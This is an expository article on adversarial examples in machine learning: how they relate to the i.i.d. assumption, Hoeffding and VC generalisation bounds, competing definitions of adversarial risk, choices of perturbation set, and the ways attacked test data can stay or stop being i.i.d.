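# Adversarial examples, the i.i.d. assumption and generalisation bounds

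## What the i.i.d. assumption says and what learning theory proves from it

Adversarial examples are inputs chosen to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, the input is an ordinary photograph with a change too small for a person to notice, and the model classifies unaltered photographs with high accuracy. Statistical learning theory studies mathematically when a model that makes few errors on a sample of data will also make few errors on new data. Its standard results assume that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). A model that is nearly always right on new photographs but nearly always wrong on imperceptibly altered ones seems to contradict these results. Whether it does depends on exactly what the i.i.d. assumption says and what follows from it.

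### Risk, measured and true

The results concern supervised classification. A learner receives a training sample of n pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is its label, and returns a classifier f, a rule that assigns a label to every possible input. In the standard framework, described in *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), an unknown probability distribution P, called the data distribution, generates the pairs. P can take any form, and it covers inputs and labels jointly, so the same input can have different labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the example of guessing a person's sex from their height. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, every classifier errs on at least 40% of people of that height, however much data it was trained on.

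The standard risk of f is the probability that it errs on a fresh pair from P:

R(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y]

We can't compute this number because we don't know P, so we compute the measured risk R̂(f) instead, which is the fraction of a sample that f gets wrong. Most of the theory is about the gap between the two.

Learning theory usually compares the learner with a hypothesis class H, such as all neural networks with a given architecture. The learner should do nearly as well as the best member of H. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) also uses this benchmark. In the realisable setting, some member of H has zero risk. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, so the target is the lowest risk that H allows.

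### The two halves of the assumption

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) gives the i.i.d. assumption in its usual form, that all training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. "Identically distributed" means that one fixed distribution P generates every example, and "independent" means that the outcome of one draw does not affect any other.

Independence and identical distribution can fail separately. Suppose a tester draws one medical scan from P and copies it ten thousand times. Each copy has distribution P, but the set contains no more evidence than the one scan, and the measured risk on it is either 0 or 100%. Suppose instead that the tester draws ten thousand scans independently, but at a hospital whose machine differs from the one that supplied the training data. The draws are then independent, but the distribution has changed. Goodfellow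 (2019) makes the same distinction in *A Research Agenda*, where he argues that an attacker can violate either assumption.

Data can violate the i.i.d. assumption without any attacker. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf accept independence for handwritten digits from many different writers but reject it for drug discovery, where laboratory tests are expensive and chemists hand-pick the compounds they label. Even when a data set satisfies the assumption, it may differ from the data a model receives in use. When Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, a state-of-the-art vision model gave the picture only one tag, "material". Benchmark pictures tend to be cleaner. In the theorems, P is whatever process produced the sample, so they apply to a deployed system only if the same process produces its inputs.

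### The guarantee for a fixed classifier

Take a classifier f that is already fixed, and a held-out test set of n examples that played no part in choosing it. Score each example 1 if f errs on it and 0 if not. Because every example comes from P, each score has the same mean, R(f). Because the examples are independent, chance deviations tend to cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality puts a number on the cancelling:

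Pr[R(f) ≥ R̂(f) + ε] ≤ exp(−2nε²)

The proof bounds the probability that the total score falls short of its mean by nε or more. For any s > 0, this probability is at most exp(−snε) times the expected value of exp(s × shortfall). Because the examples are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, one per example, and each factor is at most exp(s²/8) when scores lie between 0 and 1. The resulting bound, exp(−snε + ns²/8), is smallest at s = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²).

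Suppose that f errs on 2% of 10,000 test examples. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, and solving for ε gives √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.012, so the true error is at most about 3.2%. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the two-sided form, which has a factor of 2 in front and also limits how far the true risk can lie below the measured one. It would give an upper limit of 3.4% here. The margin ε is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes 40,000 examples. The 95% refers to the draw of the test set, so at most one test set in twenty will be unrepresentative enough for the limit to fail.

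The formula does not depend on the number of pixels or the size of the model. It holds for a straight line and for a network with a billion parameters, provided that nobody used the test set to choose between candidate models.

### Why a learned classifier needs more

The same calculation isn't valid on the training sample, because the learner used that sample to pick f. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme example. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the label is −1 below one half and +1 from there on. The learner memorises the training pairs and answers +1 to any input it hasn't stored. Its measured risk is 0, but on fresh inputs it errs half the time, no better than random guessing. Hoeffding's inequality shows that, for each classifier separately, measured risk is unlikely to be far from true risk. But picking the classifier with the fewest training errors tends to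 favour those whose measured risk happens to fall below their true risk.

The remedy is to bound the gaps of all the candidates at once. If H has m members, the probability that at least one of them has a gap of ε or more is at most the sum of the m separate probabilities, which is at most 2m exp(−2nε²). The margin widens surprisingly little as m grows. With 10,000 examples, the 95% margin is about 3.0 percentage points for a million classifiers, compared with 1.4 for a single classifier.

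Uniform convergence means that, with high probability over the sample, the measured and true risks are close for every classifier in the class H at once. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, summarises it as "what you see is what you get". It justifies empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in H with the lowest measured risk. Suppose the two risks differ by at most ε for every classifier in H, and call the classifier with the lowest true risk the best one. The chosen classifier's true risk is at most ε above its measured risk, which is no higher than the best classifier's measured risk. The best classifier's measured risk is at most ε above its true risk, so the chosen classifier's true risk is at most 2ε above the best classifier's.

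Most useful classes are infinite, so m has to be replaced by a different count. Two classifiers that assign the same labels to a set of inputs have the same measured risk on it, so the proof can count the distinct labellings H can produce instead. It does this by comparing the risk on the sample with the risk on an imaginary second sample of the same size, which stands in for the unknown true risk. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number d of inputs that H can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. They can separate the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot separate any set of four points in all sixteen. Once n exceeds d, the number of labellings is at most (en/d)^d, where e is the base of natural logarithms. This bound is a polynomial in n, so its product with the exponentially shrinking term in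 Hoeffding's inequality tends to zero as n grows.

The resulting generalisation bound, in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's version, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in H:

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (4/n) × [ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)] )

Here N is the largest number of labellings that H can produce on 2n inputs. The constants vary between textbooks. For a class of VC dimension 10, the added term at 95% confidence is about 19 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 2.3 with a million. A bound that holds for every possible P is often loose for a particular P, as von Luxburg and Schölkopf warn.

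### The standard sample sizes

Turned round, such results tell a learner how many examples are enough. The usual criterion is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's classifier has risk within ε of the best in H, whatever P is. Ben-David and colleagues give the optimal sample complexities, up to constant factors:

| Setting | Examples needed |
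|---|---|
| Realisable | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε |
| Agnostic | (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² |

With d = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the leading term is 100,000 in the realisable setting and 10 million in the agnostic setting. In the realisable setting, a single error eliminates a classifier. A classifier with risk above ε makes no error on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is negligible once n is several times 1/ε. In the agnostic setting, every classifier may err, so the learner has to tell apart classifiers whose error rates differ by ε. This is like telling a fair coin from one with a bias of ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

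In the realisable case, a textbook bound says that a learner that returns any member of H without training errors needs at most on the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also states this bound. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed the log(1/ε) factor with an improper learner, which may return a classifier outside H. Proper learners, which must return a member of H, cannot avoid this factor in general.

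A construction in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) shows why d/ε examples are necessary. In it, H can label d + 1 points in every possible way. One point has probability 1 − 4ε, and the other d points share the remaining 4ε equally. The labels the learner has seen carry no information about the labels of the rare points it hasn't seen, so it can only guess those and gets about half of them wrong. To keep its risk below ε, it must see roughly half of the rare points. Only a fraction 4ε of draws land on a rare point, so this takes on the order of d/ε draws.

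These theorems alone do not explain the accuracy of modern networks. Ben-David and colleagues mention the finding that deep networks can fit even random labels almost perfectly. A class that can fit every labelling of its n training inputs has VC dimension at least n, which makes the bound above useless. Sterkenburg reports wider doubts about whether the theory can explain how such networks generalise. The held-out guarantee avoids this problem because it does not depend on H, so it is the relevant one when the classifier is a deep network.

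### An average over P

Under all these guarantees, a certain average over P is small with high probability over the draw of the sample. The average weights each input by how often P produces it and does not otherwise depend on where the errors lie.

A bound on the standard risk only weakly limits the error rate within a region. If the standard risk is at most 3.2%, the error rate is at most 6.4% within a region that holds half of the probability, but the classifier may be wrong everywhere in a region that holds 3%. The bound does not constrain the classifier on a set of probability zero, and in a space of continuous inputs every single point can be such a set. Similarly, in the construction with the rare points, a learner can meet its target while misclassifying a quarter of them, and the theorem does not restrict which quarter.

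The 95% confidence refers to the random draw of the sample, and the error rate is an average over all the inputs that P generates. Neither gives the probability that the classifier is right about a particular photograph.

### The discovery of 2013

Two groups found at about the same time how easily someone can locate the errors. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes an attack that starts from an input the classifier handles correctly and changes its features step by step in the direction that most lowers the classifier's score, within a limit on the total change. One target was a linear support vector machine, a classifier with a flat boundary, that detected malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past it. In another demonstration,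 the attack altered a handwritten 3 until a similar classifier labelled it a 7.

Late in the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choice. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet classified every one shown in the paper as an ostrich.

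Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and it misclassified 2% of the test set. That set has 10,000 images, so the calculation above from Hoeffding's bound applies unchanged. They then altered the test images, with a typical change per pixel of about 6% of the range from black to white, and the network misclassified all of them. With random noise of about the same size, its error was 2.2%.

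Adversarial training, the main practical defence, searches for altered training examples that the current model gets wrong and trains the model to label them correctly. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) describes robust empirical risk minimisation as its mathematical counterpart. This method picks the classifier in H that errs on the fewest training examples, where misclassifying any permitted alteration of an example counts as an error on that example.

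Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the existence of such inputs "appears to be in contradiction" with the network's ability to generalise, and suggested that they might be too improbable to turn up in a test set. Biggio and colleagues had already observed that minimising risk does little to constrain a classifier's score in regions where the data distribution has almost no mass. Yet the altered digits lie very close to digits that P does produce, and a network misclassifies all of them even though its standard risk is, with 95% confidence, below 3.2%. Is the guarantee false for these inputs, or does it not cover them?

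## Competing definitions of adversarial risk

The guarantee for Szegedy and colleagues' small network covers only its standard risk. The network's failure on altered digits means that some other probability is high, but identifying it requires a definition of adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, find no agreed definition in the literature. The proposed definitions give different values for the same classifier, and only some allow a classifier that is never wrong to have adversarial examples.

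In every definition, P produces an input x, and an attacker who knows the classifier f may replace x with any x′ in the perturbation set U(x). This set contains x itself, and for images it is usually a ball (all points within a fixed distance of x). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the definitions by what the new prediction f(x′) must differ from for the attack to succeed. Stating them all requires a true label c(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that P never produces.

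### Four definitions

The corrupted-instance risk compares the new prediction with the label of the original input:

(a) Pr[f(x′) ≠ c(x) for some x′ in U(x)]

One definition assumes that the attacker has corrupted the input x and that the classifier f should still give the original label, c(x). *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls this the "constant-in-the-ball" risk, because f is safe at x only if it outputs c(x) everywhere in U(x), the set of inputs the attacker can turn x into.

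The prediction-change risk leaves true labels out and compares the new prediction with the old one:

(b) Pr[f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in U(x)]

Diochnos and colleagues attribute this version to Szegedy and colleagues, among others.

The error-region risk asks whether the attacker can reach any input that the classifier gets wrong, judged by that input's own label:

(c) Pr[f(x′) ≠ c(x′) for some x′ in U(x)]

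Gourdeau and colleagues call it "exact-in-the-ball", because f has to agree with c at every point of U(x).

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed a stricter test for the attacker. The new prediction must differ from the original label, and the change must not have altered the true label:

(d) Pr[f(x′) ≠ c(x) and c(x′) = c(x) for some x′ in U(x)]

We can call this the label-preserving risk. In Suggala and colleagues' version, a reference classifier, such as human vision, supplies the true labels. They also subtract the standard error, so an input the model being evaluated already gets wrong doesn't count as an adversarial success.

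### A threshold on an interval

A one-dimensional example shows how the four definitions differ. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, with true label 1 if x is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The classifier uses a threshold of 0.52 instead, and the attacker can move any input by up to 0.05 in either direction. Without an attacker, the classifier errs only between 0.5 and 0.52, so its standard risk is 0.02.

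Under (a), the attacker succeeds on an input with label 0 (below 0.5) by pushing it up to 0.52, which is possible from 0.47 upwards. The attacker succeeds on an input with label 1 (above 0.5) by pulling it below 0.52, which is possible from below 0.57. The vulnerable inputs lie between 0.47 and 0.57, so the risk is 0.10. Under (b), the vulnerable inputs are those within 0.05 of the classifier's threshold, which is the same interval. Under (c), the attacker must move the input to a point between 0.5 and 0.52, where the classifier is wrong. This is possible from anywhere between 0.45 and 0.57, so the risk is 0.12. Under (d), inputs below 0.5 are not vulnerable, because the classifier outputs 0 on every point whose label is 0. Only inputs between 0.5 and 0.57 are vulnerable, so the risk is 0.07. Subtracting the standard error of 0.02, as Suggala and colleagues do, leaves 0.05.

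The same calculation for two other classifiers completes the comparison:

| Classifier | Standard risk | (a) Corrupted instance | (b) Prediction change | (c) Error region | (d) Label-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Threshold at 0.50 (perfect) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

### The perfect classifier

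The perfect classifier has a risk of 0.10 under (a). When the attacker moves 0.49 to 0.51, the classifier outputs 1, which is the true label of 0.51 but not of 0.49. Whether this is an error depends on what the attacker has changed. If a patient's blood value is 0.49 and someone has tampered with the reading, the diagnosis for 0.51 is wrong, and (a) is the right measure. If the blood value itself has risen to 0.51, the diagnosis is correct, and (c) is the better measure.

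No classifier has a risk below 0.10 under (a) in this example. We can pair each input x between 0.4 and 0.5 with x + 0.1, which has the opposite label. The attacker can move both inputs to their midpoint, where any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The paired inputs have a total probability of 0.2, so at least 0.1 is vulnerable. Pydi and Jog describe the general result for two equally common classes. The lowest achievable risk under (a) is half the largest share of one class that we can match with the other class in pairs no more than two radii apart. That share is a fifth in this example, which gives 0.10. The risk can therefore be zero only if the two classes lie at least two radii apart.

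*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) calls any classifier that attains this minimum an "adversarial Bayes classifier". In the example, every threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 attains it. Minimising (a) therefore can't locate the true threshold, and a classifier that is wrong on 5% of unaltered inputs has the same risk under (a) as one that is never wrong.

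### Classifiers that never change their answer

The classifier that always answers 0 has zero prediction-change risk, although it is wrong half the time. A low prediction-change risk shows only that the classifier is stable, so it is informative only together with the standard risk.

Risk (a) penalises the constant classifier for its wrong answers, but it too becomes lower for a constant classifier than for the perfect one as the perturbation set grows. In the example, the perfect classifier's risk under (a) is twice the radius, so once the radius exceeds 0.25, the risk exceeds 0.5 and always answering 0 is better. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, gives cases in which the smallest possible change is enough. The inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and the attacker can flip one bit. If the label is 1 exactly when the number of ones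 is odd, every flip changes it, so the perfect classifier has risk 1 under (a), while a constant classifier has risk 1/2. If the label is 1 only when three particular bits are all 1, the perfect classifier has risk 1/2 and the constant answer 0 has risk 1/8.

A classifier can also be too stable. In the threshold example, (c) exceeds (a) because the attacker can move inputs between 0.45 and 0.47 past 0.5, where the true label becomes 1 but the classifier still answers 0. Diochnos and colleagues study this on rules that require certain bits all to be 1. Suppose the true rule requires three bits, and the learned rule requires those three and 17 others. A random input typically has about ten of the twenty bits at 0, so both rules reject it. The attacker has to flip about ten bits on average to make the learned rule accept, so the classifier looks very robust when measured by prediction change.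 But flipping only the zeros among the three relevant bits, about 1.5 on average, makes the true answer 1 while the learned rule still rejects. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the average number of flips needed grows with the length of the learned rule under (b), and with the length of the shorter rule under (c).

For such reasons, Diochnos and colleagues prefer (c) and use it for geometric results on how small changes magnify a low error rate. Gourdeau and colleagues also prefer it. Its drawback is that P does not determine its value. P fixes the labels of the inputs it produces, but (c) also depends on the labels of inputs that only an attacker would produce. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example in which the first two bits of every natural input are equal. The label might be the first bit or the second, and no amount of data can distinguish these possibilities. Once an attacker flips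 one of the two bits, the two possible labels differ, so any classifier the learner returns has an error-region risk of at least 1/2 under one of the possibilities. Computing the corrupted-instance risk requires only the label of the original input, which is in the test set.

### When the choice matters

If the true label is constant on U(x) for every x drawn from P, then c(x′) = c(x), and (a), (c) and (d) describe the same event. If the classifier is also right on all unaltered inputs, (b) describes that event too. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions hold in some natural settings, such as altered photographs that look unchanged to people. The choice of definition therefore makes little difference for the altered digits and photographs of 2013.

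The choice of definition matters more in the dispute about whether accuracy and robustness conflict. Suggala and colleagues argue that part of the apparent conflict comes from definition (a). If two nearby inputs have different true labels, a classifier that is right on both must change its answer between them, and (a) penalises that change. They prove that the conflict disappears under their version of (d), which uses an optimal classifier as the reference. Any classifier that minimises the standard risk plus a multiple of the adversarial risk then also has the lowest possible standard risk, if the learner can choose among all classifiers. Under (a), the same holds if some optimal classifier gives the same answer everywhere within the attacker's radius of almost every input. If none does, putting enough weight on robustness lowers accuracy.

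They checked this with inputs drawn from two squares separated by a gap of width 2. In one square 70% of the labels were +1, and in the other 30%, so no classifier can have a standard risk below 0.3. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 examples to minimise the two risks together reached a standard risk of 0.3 when the attacker's radius was at most 1, half the gap. At larger radii, their standard risk rose when robustness was weighted heavily.

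A classifier can still be vulnerable under the stricter definition. Suggala and colleagues describe one that puts the correct weights on a few relevant features and a tiny weight on each of many irrelevant ones. Because the irrelevant features vary independently, their contributions largely cancel on natural inputs, but an attacker can change the features so that their contributions add up. With a million irrelevant features of standard deviation 1, and relevant features that allow the best classifier an error rate of about 0.1%, this classifier errs on about 0.2% of natural inputs. Changing each irrelevant feature by 0.018 raises its error rate to 99.8%. These changes don't affect the true labels, so nearly all the errors also count under (d).

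### An average over P of a modified loss

From here on, adversarial risk means (a), the usual choice in learning theory. Only the label that comes with x enters the formula, so we can write y for it and drop the assumption that each input has a single true label:

R_adv(f) = Pr[f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x)]

As before, (x, y) is a fresh pair from P. To see how this relates to the standard risk, score each pair as follows:

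ℓ(f, x, y) = 1 if f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x), and 0 otherwise

The adversarial risk is the expected value of this score when P generates the pair. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) defines it the same way for any loss function, as the expectation under P of the largest loss within the perturbation set. The attacker's search is part of the loss and happens after P has generated the pair, so the pairs are still i.i.d.

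The held-out guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies unchanged to adversarial risk. If U(x) is wide enough to contain Szegedy and colleagues' alterations, their network's measured adversarial risk is 100%, and with 95% confidence its true adversarial risk is at least 98.8%. This is compatible with the 3.2% upper bound on its standard risk, because the two risks are averages of different functions under the same P. Bounds that hold for a whole hypothesis class at once are harder to prove, because the modified loss changes which patterns of errors the class can produce.

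Adversarial risk is hard to measure because a failed attack doesn't prove that the score is 0. As Diochnos and colleagues point out, the score is 1 if a harmful x′ exists, even if nobody could find it with a feasible amount of computation. Goodfellow therefore treats reported accuracies under attack as upper limits, which a better attack could lower.

Since x belongs to U(x), an input that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts towards the adversarial risk. Taking these inputs out gives a useful split:

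R_adv(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y] + Pr[f(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in U(x)]

The first term is the standard risk. The second, which *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) calls the boundary risk, is the probability that the classifier classifies x correctly but misclassifies some permitted alteration of it. The classifier with its threshold at 0.52 has a standard risk of 0.02 and a boundary risk of 0.08, while the perfect classifier has 0 and 0.10. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) uses the same split to design a training method called TRADES. One term of its training objective rewards accuracy on unaltered examples, and the other pushes the decision boundary away from the data. TRADES won the final round of the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

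The expected score exists only if P assigns a probability to the set of inputs on which the score is 1. Pydi and Jog show that this condition can fail. The usual theory assigns probabilities to Borel sets, which are built from open sets by countably many elementary operations. For every radius, there is a Borel set such that the points within that radius of it do not form a Borel set. A classifier that outputs 1 exactly on such a Borel set has no well-defined adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog repair the definition by extending P to a somewhat larger family of sets. They say the problem may be harmless in applied work, but report that it has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

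### Choosing the perturbation set

None of the formulas specifies what U(x) should contain. Ideally, Goodfellow would test a classifier on every possible input, but nobody knows the labels of arbitrary inputs, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. A distance ball is a substitute that needs no new labels, because we assume that every input near a test image has the same label. The radius should therefore be as large as possible without changing the class, whether or not people can see the difference. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the ball models an attacker who wants to escape notice.

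On this account, a good distance puts harmlessly altered copies of an image close to it and images of other classes far away. Goodfellow compares several distances on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, leaving out the digit 1 because many 1s look like 7s. In straight-line distance (the L2 norm), the closest two images of different digits, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves an image by 4.8 and leaves the digit readable. An L2 ball wide enough to include this noise can therefore also include a different digit.

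The L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel, better separates noise from a change of digit. The noise is at distance 0.3 and the closest different digit is at 0.76. Since 0.76 is more than twice 0.3, even the balls of radius 0.3 around the closest pair do not overlap, so the adversarial risk on these images could be zero.

How far an input can be perturbed before its true label changes is an empirical question. Suggala and colleagues reproduce images in which a change to 4.5% of the pixels may have altered the true label. They also cite a user study on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, which suggests that true labels can change once the L∞ radius exceeds 0.1. That is larger than the radii in common use, but they consider it unclear whether true labels stay the same everywhere within those radii. Using a single radius for all inputs is also crude, since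 an ambiguous digit may be one stroke away from another digit while a clear one is not. Gourdeau's thesis mentions that Chowdhury and Urner proposed letting the standard of robustness vary across inputs for this reason.

Even where the original label holds throughout the ball, the ball covers only a small part of what an attacker can do. Goodfellow describes the norm-ball problem as a toy game that is useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, but remote from most practical security. An attacker who alters a stop sign has no reason to stay within a fixed distance of a test photograph. Robustness within one ball also transfers poorly to others. A well-known MNIST model withstood months of public attacks within the L∞ ball, but attackers broke it by switching to an L1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels. Proofs of robustness had the same limitation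 when Goodfellow wrote, because each applied to one particular ball.

Other kinds of data need other perturbation sets. For malware detection, Goodfellow suggests changes to the code that preserve what the program does. These changes can be very large by any numerical measure of distance, but the label stays the same because a program that does the same harm is still malware.

Text has no accepted equivalent of the small pixel changes used for images. Its units are discrete, and the obvious measures of distance between texts correspond poorly to differences in meaning. Adding "not" to a film review can reverse its label, while a paraphrase that shares almost no words with the original preserves it. The analogue of Goodfellow's proposal for malware would be to allow any rewrite that preserves meaning, but judging whether two passages mean the same thing is itself a language task with no simple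 formula. Lists of permitted synonyms or spelling errors are precise, but they omit most of what a person could write.

If an attacker can submit any text, the perturbation set contains every possible input. Under (a), only classifiers that give the same answer to every input can then have a risk below 1. Definition (c) still makes sense, since it requires the classifier to be right on every input, but to measure it we would need the labels that the distance ball was meant to supply.

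## Whether perturbed inputs break the "identically distributed" half

The guarantee for a fixed classifier limits its error rate on fresh examples from P, but an attacker's inputs are not drawn from P. Some researchers therefore describe adversarial examples as violations of the i.i.d. assumption. Others reply that adversarial examples are consistent with the theory. Both are right, because the first claim is about how attacked inputs are produced and the second is about which classifiers can satisfy the guarantee.

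### The argument for a violation

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The guarantee limits the error rate on inputs that come from P.
2. An attacker's inputs come from a different distribution.
3. Therefore, the guarantee does not limit the error rate on an attacker's inputs.

Goodfellow spells out the second premise in his 2019 research agenda. A typical attack starts from a pair (x, y) drawn from P. It replaces x with the permitted alteration that gives the model the highest loss, or with the highest-loss alteration found by a search that takes little compute. The search is often partly random. The resulting pairs follow a new distribution, the attack distribution Q. Goodfellow observes that most attacks up to 2019 violated the identical-distribution assumption in this way but kept the test examples independent.

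Schölkopf (2019), in *Causality for Machine Learning*, describes adversarial attacks as "tiny but targeted violations of the IID assumption". Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write that attacks "clearly constitute violations" of the assumption. They add that statistical learning is fine for anyone who only wants predictions on i.i.d. data. In their view, a statistical model is accurate only while the conditions that produced its data stay the same, and its predictions can be arbitrarily wrong once someone intervenes in those conditions.

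The first premise restates the theorem, but the second needs support because attacked images look like natural ones. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) argues for it by contradiction: if adversarial examples had the same distribution as ordinary ones, the classifier would classify them correctly. The argument works for input-label pairs. If Q equalled P, Szegedy and colleagues' small network would err on about 2% of attacked digits, but it errs on all of them.

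*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* concludes that a statistical test should be able to detect the difference. That doesn't follow if the test uses only the inputs. In the earlier example, inputs are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the classifier has the correct threshold of 0.5, and the attacker can move inputs by up to 0.05. If the attacker adds 0.05 to every input between 0.45 and 0.5 and subtracts 0.05 from every input between 0.5 and 0.55, the inputs are still uniform, so no test on inputs alone can detect the attack. Yet the classifier now mislabels a tenth of them, the highest error rate any attack within this radius can achieve.

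If every input has a single true label and the alterations preserve it, an attack that changes the error rate must also change the distribution of inputs, because the inputs determine the labels. Even then, testing for that change needs a batch of inputs. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) requires a test to accept a batch from the original distribution P with a probability fixed in advance and to reject a batch of attacked images almost always. The first requirement rules out a test that rejects every batch.

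### The small-measure reply

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, point out that adversarial examples are compatible with ordinary generalisation "as long as they occupy only a small total measure under the data distribution", where "measure" means probability. The errors can have a tiny probability under P even when an attacker can reach one from almost every input.

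Suppose P picks an even number from 0 to 98, all equally likely, and the label is 1 from 50 upwards and 0 below. The attacker can add or subtract 1. Compare two classifiers:

- The threshold classifier answers 1 from 50 upwards and 0 below.
- The parity classifier gives the correct answer on every even number and the wrong answer on every odd number.

Both classifiers have a standard risk of zero. The attacker can fool the threshold classifier only by moving 50 to 49, so its adversarial risk is 2%. The parity classifier's adversarial risk is 100%, because every even number has an odd neighbour. It still satisfies the guarantee, because P never produces an odd number.

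The parity classifier has adversarial examples even if nobody ever submits one and every input it receives is an i.i.d. draw from P, so their existence does not violate the assumption. A violation also does not always cause errors. Adding 1 to every input completely violates identical distribution, but the threshold classifier still makes no errors.

The small-measure reply resolves the apparent contradiction that puzzled Szegedy and colleagues, but it doesn't help a defender, whose inputs come from an attacker. It also doesn't explain why real networks' errors, like the parity classifier's, lie so close to natural inputs.

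### What remains i.i.d. during an attack

An attack at test time does not change the training sample. If that sample was i.i.d., every theorem that bounds the classifier's standard risk still holds during the attack.

The attacked examples can also be i.i.d., but from a distribution Q of attacked pairs instead of P. Suppose the classifier f is frozen and a fixed procedure attacks each held-out example separately, with its own random numbers if it uses any. Each attacked pair is then the same function of an independent draw, so the attacked pairs are independent draws from Q. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to R_Q(f), the probability that f errs on a pair from Q, just as it does to the standard risk.

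Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with projected gradient descent, which raises the loss in small steps and returns to the permitted ball after each one. The network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones. The test set has 10,000 images, which gives a two-sided margin of 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. So if nobody used the test set to choose the network, its true error rate under this attack is between 51.6% and 54.4% at that confidence level.

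That interval holds for one attack on one network. A stronger attack has a different Q and a higher error rate, so 51.6% is a lower bound on the adversarial risk. Goodfellow notes that the usual metric averages over randomly drawn starting points and takes the worst case only over the perturbations, so it doesn't cover an attacker who can also choose the starting point.

In use, a system may receive a mixture of natural and attacked inputs. If each input independently has probability p of being an attacked one, the mixture is itself a single distribution, and the error rate is

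(1 − p) R(f) + p R_Q(f)

Suppose a defence raises the error rate on natural inputs by a and lowers it on attacked inputs by b. It reduces total errors only if p, the share of inputs that are attacked, is greater than a/(a + b). In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow makes this comparison for a defence called ALP on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ALP was preferable to an undefended network only if attackers supplied at least about 7.1% of the inputs. The calculation assumes that p is the same for both networks, but Goodfellow warns that attackers may target the weaker one more often. A better attack could also change the break-even share.

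### When attacked examples stop being i.i.d.

The held-out argument fails on training images, whether or not they have been attacked. Accuracy under attack can be much higher on training images than on test images, by about 50 percentage points for Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

The argument also fails if the attacker fits one perturbation to the entire test set, for example by searching for the pattern that causes the most errors when added to all 10,000 images. Each attacked image then depends on all the others through the pattern. The measured error rate tends to overstate how well the pattern would work on new images, because the attacker chose the pattern for its success on these. Fitting the pattern on one set of images and measuring the error rate on another solves the problem, because the pattern is fixed before the measurement.

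Even the overfitted measurement gives a valid lower bound on the adversarial risk. Each success shows that the image has a harmful alteration within U(x). Whether an image has one depends only on that image and f, so the fraction of test images that have one is an average of independent scores. This fraction is at least as large as the error rate that the pattern achieves.

Attacking each image several times also creates dependence. One data set in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* contains four altered versions of every CIFAR-10 test image, produced by an attack called Square. The measured dependence was stronger within this set than within natural images. Treating the 40,000 results as independent would give a margin of 0.7 percentage points, half the correct one. Averaging the four results for each original image leaves 10,000 independent scores between 0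 and 1, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives the usual margin of 1.4 points.

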